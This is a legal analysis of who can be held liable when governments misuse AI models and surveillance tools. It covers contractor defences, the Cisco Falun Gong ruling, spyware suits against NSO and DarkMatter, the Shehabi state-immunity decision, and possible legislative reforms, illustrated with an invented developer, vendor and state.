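If a developer gives in to the government and the US government misuses the model, a victim might sue the developer in an American court. The developer's protection would then depend largely on how closely the government directed the developer's actions.

The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash off the coast of Virginia. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards and that water pressure had held it shut. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal law can block such a claim, because a jury would otherwise be second-guessing a design the government had chosen. The manufacturer has to show that:

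1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment conformed to them
3. the manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

A general-purpose model will often fail the first test. The Department of War tests each Claude model before approving it, but Anthropic decides how to train it. The defence would be stronger for a special version if the department had specified, for example, which requests the model should stop refusing.

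A developer meets the third *Boyle* test if it shows the department its test results and explains that the model misidentifies people, but it loses the defence if it hides those results to win the contract.

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Hencely v. Fluor* in April 2026. In 2016 an Afghan employee of a subcontractor built a suicide vest while working at Bagram Airfield, the main American base in Afghanistan, and detonated it among soldiers gathering for a race. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, suffered severe brain injuries. Hencely sued the main contractor, Fluor, after an army investigation found that it had failed to supervise the man properly.

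The lower courts had blocked Hencely's claim because it arose from combat. They relied on an exception in the statute that lets people sue the US government. This exception keeps the government immune for its combat activities. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead by 6–3, because the exception protects the government and the statute excludes contractors from its definition of a federal agency. Fluor couldn't rely on *Boyle* either, because the military hadn't ordered or authorised the conduct Hencely complained about. The Court didn't decide whether Fluor was negligent.

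*Hencely* also weakens *Koohi*, which protected the companies behind the *Vincennes*'s air defence system, because *Koohi* relied partly on the same combat exception. Families from Minab would now have a better argument against a supplier, but it would still be far from certain to succeed. In *Koohi*, the Navy had chosen to use the system and fired the missiles itself, whereas Fluor was accused of breaking the military's instructions.

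Under *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), contractors have another defence when they do what the government has validly authorised and told them to do. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that this is a defence to liability rather than an immunity from being sued, so a contractor usually can't appeal a court's rejection of it until the case is over.

An any-lawful-use clause gives the developer little protection under *Boyle* or *Yearsley*, which require precise orders. The clause permits the government to use the model, but it doesn't specify a design or instruct the developer to do anything. If the government used the Defense Production Act instead, the developer could rely on a section of the Act that protects it from damages for acts that result from complying with an order.

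These defences protect the US government's own choices, so they wouldn't help D or V if they were sued over a commercial sale to the police of state A.

### Whether giving up restrictions means giving up responsibility

A developer that gives up its restrictions can argue that it is no longer responsible for how the government uses its model. It can say that the government insisted on making the decisions, and that a developer that can't see the prompts or stop a strike shouldn't have to pay for uses it had no right to forbid. The developer could also bargain for protection. American law lets the Pentagon promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually dangerous work. Victims could then still sue the company, but the government would pay.

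The opposing argument is that the restriction was a safeguard. A factory owner who removes a machine's guard because a customer wants faster production is no less responsible for the injuries. The developer also knows more than most suppliers, since it wrote the restriction after testing the model. Because it told the department that the model was unsafe for a particular use, it can't later claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

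Suppose a developer's tests show that one in every 200 people its model identifies as a wanted suspect is innocent. Its contract forbids arrests based only on the model's output, but a government demands that a clause allowing any lawful use replace this ban. The developer agrees, and police arrest 20,000 people the model identified without checking the matches. About 100 of them are innocent. If the developer shared its test results, the police chose to accept the errors and should carry most of the blame. If it withheld them, it misled the only people who could have added a check, and it should pay a large share of the damages.

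The clause has less legal effect than either side suggests. It doesn't affect state responsibility, and it hardly affects accomplice liability, since agreeing to unspecified lawful uses isn't the same as knowing about a crime. It mainly affects negligence, where a court would ask whether a careful company, knowing what this one knew at the time, would have dropped the safeguard for this customer.

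The developer should remain responsible for what it knew when it agreed, including the model's failures and the customer's record, but not for later uses it could neither see nor stop. The question of its responsibility comes up again whenever it supplies a new version, because it can then refuse or ask for the limit to be restored.

A court should count a developer's ban on a use in the developer's favour only if the developer did what it could to enforce the ban. If any ban is enough to excuse the developer, companies can copy a standard ban into their contracts and never check whether anyone obeys it. But if a lawyer can tell the jury that a ban proves the developer foresaw the use, the developer's safest course is to ban nothing. For an installed copy, enforcement might mean asking the customer questions and withholding the next version if the answers were bad.

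In the invented example, the police of state A might insist that V's contract allow any lawful use, and V might ask D for the same term. The law of A may well make it a crime to criticise the government, so the clause would let A's police decide that ranking dissidents is lawful. State A can't label D a supply chain risk in D's own country, and D would lose only one customer by refusing. If D agreed anyway, it would be hard to justify reducing its responsibility.

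## Whether victims can get a case heard

A survivor from state A could have a good claim under every rule described so far and still never get a trial. To win damages, a victim needs a law that gives a right to sue, a court with power over the defendant, and a defendant without immunity. In 2026 court rulings on surveillance technology, victims lost on the first two requirements in the United States and won on the third in Britain.

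### The claim against Cisco

In 2011 followers of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, sued the American network equipment company Cisco and two of its executives in California. Cisco asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, so the judges had to assume the plaintiffs' account was true. Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarised that account in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026).

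In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party outlawed Falun Gong organisations and began a violent campaign against their members. It wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, to find members through their internet use. Chinese engineers lacked the skill to build it, so the party invited bids from American companies. The plaintiffs allege that Cisco's chief executive met China's president and supported the system's purpose, and that Cisco's Chinese marketing promised to tailor the system to the campaign.

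Cisco won the design work in 2001. According to the plaintiffs, its engineers in San Jose then built software that recognised Falun Gong members by their patterns of internet activity and monitored them in real time. They later added video surveillance, which the authorities combined with facial recognition. The plaintiffs say officials used the stored information, including details about members' families, in sessions meant to make members renounce their beliefs.

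If these allegations are true, Cisco looks much more like vendor V than developer D, because it built a system for finding members of a persecuted group and sold it to the government persecuting them. But no court has tested the allegations at trial.

### Two statutes and two votes

The plaintiffs relied on two statutes. One, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations", but doesn't itself create a right to sue. In 1980 an appeals court let a Paraguayan family sue under it over the torture and killing of their son, and other judges followed. The Supreme Court accepted the practice in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), but said judges could recognise a new claim only if the international rule was about as definite and widely accepted as the rules recognised in 1789, and only if doing so was prudent.

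The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does let victims seek damages from an individual who, acting with a foreign state's authority, "subjects" someone to torture. They can't sue companies under it, as the Supreme Court held in 2012. Thirteen of the plaintiffs were Chinese nationals, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA*. The fourteenth, an American citizen, couldn't use the 1789 Alien Tort Statute and sued the two executives under the 1991 act.

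The trial court dismissed the case in 2014 and an appeals court revived it in 2023. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on both statutes.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that courts may not create any new claims under it for violations of international law.

One was foreign policy, because even a suit against an American company usually requires a judge to decide whether a foreign government committed atrocities. Judge Morgan Christen had made the same point in the appeals court, arguing that a court could not find Cisco liable without also finding that the Chinese Communist Party and the Ministry of Public Security had broken international law. This resembles the *Monetary Gold* problem in Nicaragua's case against Germany.

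The other reason was that the Constitution gives Congress the power to define and punish offences against the law of nations. In other areas of law, the Court had already decided that judges must not create a right to sue if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might not want it. Barrett wrote that there will always be such a reason in international human rights cases, because of the possible foreign consequences. In *Sosa*, the Court had predicted that judges could safely create a right to sue in a few cases, but Barrett replied that "this class is a null set". Congress had also provided its own remedy in the 1991 Act.

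The Court left alone claims for piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct (a promise of safe passage), three wrongs that English law recognised in the eighteenth century, but none of these claims helps a torture survivor.

The Court ruled 8–1 that the 1991 statute doesn't reach accomplices. It reasoned that Congress has written accomplice liability into other statutes but not this one. In Barrett's reading, to "subject" someone to torture means to cause them to undergo it, while an accomplice can be several steps removed from the torturer. Someone who orders torture is still liable. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed with the result but rejected any suggestion that Congress must use particular words to create accomplice liability.

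### Sotomayor's dissent

Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson on the Alien Tort Statute, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She thought judges should consider foreign policy risk case by case, and saw little risk in this one. Congress, the State Department and the first Trump administration had all condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. China wasn't a party and, unlike in an earlier case against Chinese officials, hadn't asked the court to stay out.

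She added that refusing a hearing can damage foreign relations too. Congress passed the 1789 statute partly because foreign diplomats had complained that American courts gave them no remedy. More recently, the Philippines and Papua New Guinea each urged American judges to let such suits proceed.

She also found no sign of a flood of cases. A 2022 study she cites counted 300 suits under the statute in its whole history, of which 52 succeeded. Congress had not reversed *Sosa* in the 22 years since the decision.

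Sotomayor dissented alone on the 1991 Act. She gave an example close to the Golden Shield, in which an informant passes on sensitive information about a victim so that the torturer can exploit the victim's weaknesses. In her view, the informant has "subjected" the victim to torture.

The majority has good support for saying that the Court has become very reluctant to create new rights to sue. It explains less well why judges may still hear claims about piracy but not about torture, beyond seeing no need to reconsider the older claims. Barrett is correct that the Court had never created a claim under the statute, but lower courts had, and her footnote acknowledges that some defendants paid multimillion-dollar settlements. The foreign policy argument had some support from the executive. Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) notes that the Trump administration filed a brief urging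 dismissal.

### What *Cisco* left undecided

The Court held that these two statutes give no right to sue for the kind of help Cisco allegedly gave. It therefore did not decide whether that help was complicity under international law, and did not have to choose between the knowledge test and the purpose test for accomplices.

Cisco hadn't asked the Court to decide the question either. It didn't dispute that international law clearly prohibits all seven of the abuses the plaintiffs listed, or that international law recognises aiding and abetting. Sotomayor wrote that "all agree" Cisco would have violated international norms if the allegations were true. That treats Cisco's silence as a concession, and the majority didn't adopt her reading. Even so, the Supreme Court didn't approve this kind of sale, and a French prosecutor can ignore the ruling.

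Commentators disagree about how far the ruling prevents victims from suing. *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, criticises the Court for ruling out corporate liability instead of sending the evidence back to the lower courts. EarthRights, which brought the first case of this kind against an American company in 1996, argues that the decision is not a categorical bar, because victims can still use state law, foreign law and other federal statutes. EarthRights describes the holding more accurately, though its own work depends on the cases that remain.

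The ruling soon led to other victims losing a verdict they had already won. In 2024 a jury found the military contractor CACI liable for conspiring to torture and mistreat detainees at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, and awarded three Iraqis $14 million each, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I*. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026. CACI asked for a rehearing, and after *Cisco* the same panel reconsidered the case in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Tech., Inc* (2026). On 28 August it overturned the $42 million award, as Zagaris (2026) reports in *4th Circuit Appellate Court Overturns $42 Million Abu Ghraib Jury Verdict*. It did so even though the jury had believed the plaintiffs and the case involved far less risk of offending a foreign government than the one against Cisco, because the United States had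 run the prison.

### The journalists who sued NSO

Even a victim with a clear right to sue needs a court with jurisdiction over the defendant. The journalists of El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, have spent four years on this problem.

Between June 2020 and November 2021, somebody infected the phones of El Faro's staff with NSO Group's Pegasus spyware 226 times. *Dada v. NSO Group*, a page by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents them, says the attacks intensified around the publication of major stories. Carlos Dada and his colleagues sued in California in November 2022. They accused NSO itself of breaking American law by developing and selling Pegasus and helping to deploy it, and did not rely on the Alien Tort Statute to reach a foreign government's crimes. They asked the court to make NSO return and delete their data and name the customer who had ordered the surveillance.

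On 8 March 2024 Judge James Donato dismissed Salvadoran journalists' lawsuit against NSO Group under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge decline a case better suited to another country's courts. He called the dispute "entirely foreign", according to The Record's *Appeals court revives Salvadoran journalists' lawsuit against NSO Group*. A divided appeals panel revived the case on 8 July 2025 because it thought Donato had been too hasty, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit revives El Salvador journalists' suit against Israeli spyware firm* (2025).

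On 30 September 2026 the trial court dismissed the case again, this time for lack of personal jurisdiction, which means it had no power over NSO in this dispute. Smalley's *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (2026) reports that the journalists had argued that the attacks used infrastructure in California. The Knight First Amendment Institute said in *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* (2026) that it would appeal. The change of ground may help the journalists on appeal, because appeal judges normally defer to a trial judge's view of convenience but decide questions of jurisdiction for themselves.

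American courts can usually hear any claim against a company that has its headquarters or legal home in their state. They can hear a claim against a foreign company only if it arises from something the company deliberately did in that state. In the WhatsApp case, NSO's use of servers in California helped establish that link. The journalists and their phones were in El Salvador, and NSO is in Israel.

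Two other spyware cases suggest that the victim's location matters a great deal. Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, sued NSO in Virginia, alleging that someone had used its technology to spy on her phone. The Fourth Circuit (2025) agreed with the trial judge that Virginia's federal court had no jurisdiction over NSO.

The Saudi activist Loujain Alhathloul has got further with a claim against the Emirati company DarkMatter and three of its former executives. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Karin Immergut found jurisdiction, partly because Alhathloul alleged that the defendants had hacked her while she was in the United States. The judge let the claim under the federal hacking statute proceed and dismissed the Alien Tort Statute claim, according to EFF,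 a digital rights group that represents Alhathloul. The hacking statute may not help a victim who never left El Salvador.

### Suing the state that did it

A state that spied on, detained or tortured someone has a different protection, state immunity, which rests on the idea that states are equals. The victim has to take the case somewhere other than an ordinary foreign court, though immunity doesn't make the conduct lawful. Most countries make exceptions, above all for commercial dealings.

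State immunity generally covers torture committed abroad. In *Jones v. Saudi Arabia* (2006), Britain's highest court refused to hear claims by men who said that Saudi officials had tortured them in Saudi Arabia. It held that immunity protected the individual officials as well as the state. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing suits over Nazi war crimes. The survivors from state A are in much the same position as the men in *Jones*.

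Victims have a better chance of getting a case heard when a state spies on them across a border. Saeed Shehabi, a leader of the Bahraini opposition, has lived in the United Kingdom since 1973, and Moosa Mohammed, a photographer and activist, since 2006. They allege that from about September 2011 people acting for Bahrain infected their computers with FinSpy, a program that could copy files, intercept messages and switch on the microphone and camera. They found out in 2014 and say the discovery made them psychiatrically ill.

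Two men sued Bahrain for harassment, and Bahrain claimed immunity. The UK Supreme Court decided the immunity question in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026), on the assumption that the men's account was true.

The case depended on section 5 of the State Immunity Act 1978, under which a foreign state isn't immune from claims for death, personal injury or damage to tangible property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". Bahrain's agents had probably worked from outside the UK, through a server in Bahrain. Bahrain argued that section 5 therefore didn't apply.

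On 27 July 2026 the judges ruled against Bahrain by 3–2. Lord Lloyd-Jones, Lord Hamblen and Lady Simler reasoned in these steps:

1. Section 5 refers to "an act", so one act in the United Kingdom that causes the injury is enough, even if other acts took place abroad.
2. The 1972 European Convention on State Immunity, which the Act was meant to let Britain ratify, requires the person who caused the injury to be present in the country where it happened. Parliament left that requirement out of section 5, and must have done so on purpose.
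3. Someone can carry out an act through a device. If a foreign state caused an explosion in Britain with a drone, the violation of British territory would be just as serious if the pilot were abroad.
4. Surveillance of two men in Britain, through computers in Britain, was therefore an act in Britain.

Lord Leggatt dissented. He thought an act happens where the actor is, so if an agent types commands in Bahrain, whatever the computer in London then does is an effect of the act. The same court had taken this view of the word "act" in another case the year before. He also thought Parliament couldn't have meant to break the treaty it was preparing to ratify or customary international law. He found no instance of a state refusing immunity when the foreign agent had stayed abroad. Lord Burrows also dissented and gave ten reasons for reading section 5 consistently with the Convention.

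Leggatt's argument about international law is hard to answer, because the many laws and rulings the UK Supreme Court majority cited deny immunity for injuries inside a country but don't settle the case of an agent who never entered it. The majority thought Britain had a reasonable basis for its rule and didn't reach a final view on customary international law. The majority has the better case on the words of the Act and the consequences. Under Leggatt's reading, a government could claim immunity if it killed an exile by remote control but not if it sent a poisoner. Courts elsewhere, with differently worded statutes, may not follow the British judges.

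### Three countries' answers to the same hack

American judges reached the opposite result over the same spyware. An American citizen in Maryland, under the pseudonym Kidane, alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with FinSpy and recorded his calls. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. dismissed his case. The American statute on state immunity has an exception for wrongs in the United States, but judges apply it only when the entire wrong happens there. Ethiopia had planned the attack and sent the program from abroad. All five British judges rejected this "entire tort" approach, according to *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States* (Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk, 2026).

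The European Court of Human Rights gave another answer in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), about British interception of foreigners' communications. The court had to decide whether Britain owed the two men human rights obligations at all. It held that Britain did, because the interference took place in Britain, where the intelligence agencies were, although the targets were elsewhere.

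Anstis and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the *Shehabi* ruling. The English Court of Appeal had already suggested a way to do so in *Shehabi*. A hacker abroad can act in both countries at once, as someone who fires a gun across a border does. The American rule bars a case when the act took place partly abroad, so a government can avoid liability in American courts by keeping its hackers at home.

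A victim who defeats a state's claim to immunity still has to prove the case. Shehabi and Mohammed spent six years on immunity, and their case now goes back to the High Court, where they must prove that Bahrain was responsible and that the spying caused their illness. Section 5 also excludes victims who lost only privacy or money. Anstis and colleagues describe one claimant who has won damages, the Saudi satirist Ghanem Al-Masarir. In 2026 the High Court awarded him about £100,000 for psychiatric injury and more than £2.5 million for lost earnings, after Saudi Arabia used Pegasus against him. Saudi Arabia had stopped taking part after losing on immunity, so nobody contested the evidence. Collecting the money is also difficult, because the 1978 Act protects most property that a foreign state doesn't use for commerce.

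### The routes still open

The table shows where the parties in the invented example could face a case if D has its headquarters in California, V has its headquarters in France, and the police tortured the survivors inside state A.

| Route | Developer D | Vendor V | State A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking claim in an American court | Only if D intended or agreed to a hack | Only if V took part in a hack and the court has power over V | Immune unless the entire wrong took place in the United States |
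| Claim under state or foreign law in an American court | The most realistic civil claim against D | Unlikely, since V has few American links | Immune |
| Civil claim in a French court | Unlikely | The most realistic civil claim against V | Immune |
| Criminal case in France | Difficult unless an executive is in France | Possible if executives knew about the torture | Not the state, but its officers if they go to France |
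| Claim under the 1991 torture statute | No | No | Not the state, but officers who tortured or gave the order |
| Claim in a British court under section 5 | Section 5 isn't needed, but the court must have power over D | The same | Only for an act in Britain that caused injury or damage there |

Computer-misuse claims are the best-tested way to sue a supplier of surveillance technology in the United States, but they require a hack, and V's tool may do no more than sort the police's own records. *Alhathloul* would help a victim only if A's police had hacked an exile in the United States with V's assistance.

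A claim under ordinary injury law avoids the *Cisco* ruling because it doesn't require a judge to create a right to sue. Two recent verdicts show that such claims can succeed. Just Security's *Seeking Justice the Day After SCOTUS Killed the Alien Tort Statute* reports that a Florida jury in 2024 awarded $38 million against the fruit company Chiquita, under Colombian law, for enabling atrocities in Colombia. In 2025 a New York jury awarded $20 million against the bank BNP Paribas, under Swiss law, over atrocities in Sudan. Both companies were appealing in June 2026. The BNP Paribas verdict should worry D more because a bank, like D, sells a general service that most customers use lawfully.

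Such a case is slow and expensive. The survivors' lawyers might have to prove the law of state A, France or California to an American jury, and US states often allow only two or three years to bring an injury claim. Because D is at home in California, it couldn't use NSO's defence that the court has no power over it, but it could ask a judge to send the case to another country. It would probably also repeat Barrett's foreign policy argument, since any finding against D would require a finding that A's police tortured people. That argument should carry less weight here, because the *Cisco* holding rested mainly on the principle that judges shouldn't create rights to sue, and state injury law already exists. But *Corrie v. Caterpillar* shows that judges sometimes dismiss cases on foreign policy grounds alone.

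The survivors can sue V in France, where it has its headquarters, and its distance from American courts would not protect it there. EU rules allow a company to be sued in the member state where it is based, even by claimants from outside Europe. Since a 2005 ruling by the EU's top court, judges can't decline such a case merely because another country would be more convenient. But the French court would generally apply A's law.

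French prosecutors could also investigate V, as they have Amesys and Lafarge. This would help the survivors, because the state pays for much of the investigation and victims can usually join the case. But it would require a prosecutor willing to spend years on crimes committed far away.

The officers who carried out the torture have less protection from criminal charges than from civil claims. In 2022 a German court convicted Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, of crimes against humanity that included torture at a detention centre in Damascus. He had moved to Germany, where some of his former prisoners were living as refugees. An officer who stays in state A faces little risk of prosecution unless the government changes. In the United States, survivors could sue a visiting officer under the 1991 Act, but not state A itself.

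Survivors will therefore seldom be able to sue state A in a foreign court for the torture. They may be able to complain to a regional human rights court, or to the UN Committee against Torture if A has accepted its complaints procedure. The *Shehabi* ruling would help only if A had also spied on exiles. If A's police used V's tool to choose which exiles in London to hack, and one of those exiles became ill on finding out, that exile could sue A in London for the hacking. The evidence in that case might show what V had supplied. People tortured in A's police cells could not sue on this basis.

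### What legislation would have to change

Legislatures could reopen the routes that courts have closed. Cope (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Deals Final Blow to Corporate Human Rights Accountability* that only new legislation by Congress could revive the use of the Alien Tort Statute against technology companies that help with abuses. The most direct fix would be to amend the 1991 torture statute to cover companies and accomplices. Congress did something similar for terrorism in 2016, when it passed the accomplice provision that the family in the Twitter case relied on. Congress would also have to choose a knowledge test for accomplices, because under a purpose test the amendment would achieve little against a company like V.

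A separate amendment could remove immunity for foreign states that hack people in the United States, wherever the hackers are. Members of the House of Representatives have proposed similar bills since 2019, without success. The administration asked the Supreme Court to dismiss the case against Cisco, so it seems unlikely to support a law that would bring such cases back, although a law aimed at foreign governments might appeal to it more.

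California's legislature could act without waiting for Congress. It could give torture victims a claim against companies based in the state that knowingly help with the torture, and a longer time limit for suing. Such a law would cover D. The company's lawyers would argue that a state should not make foreign policy, and they could quote some passages from *Cisco* in support.
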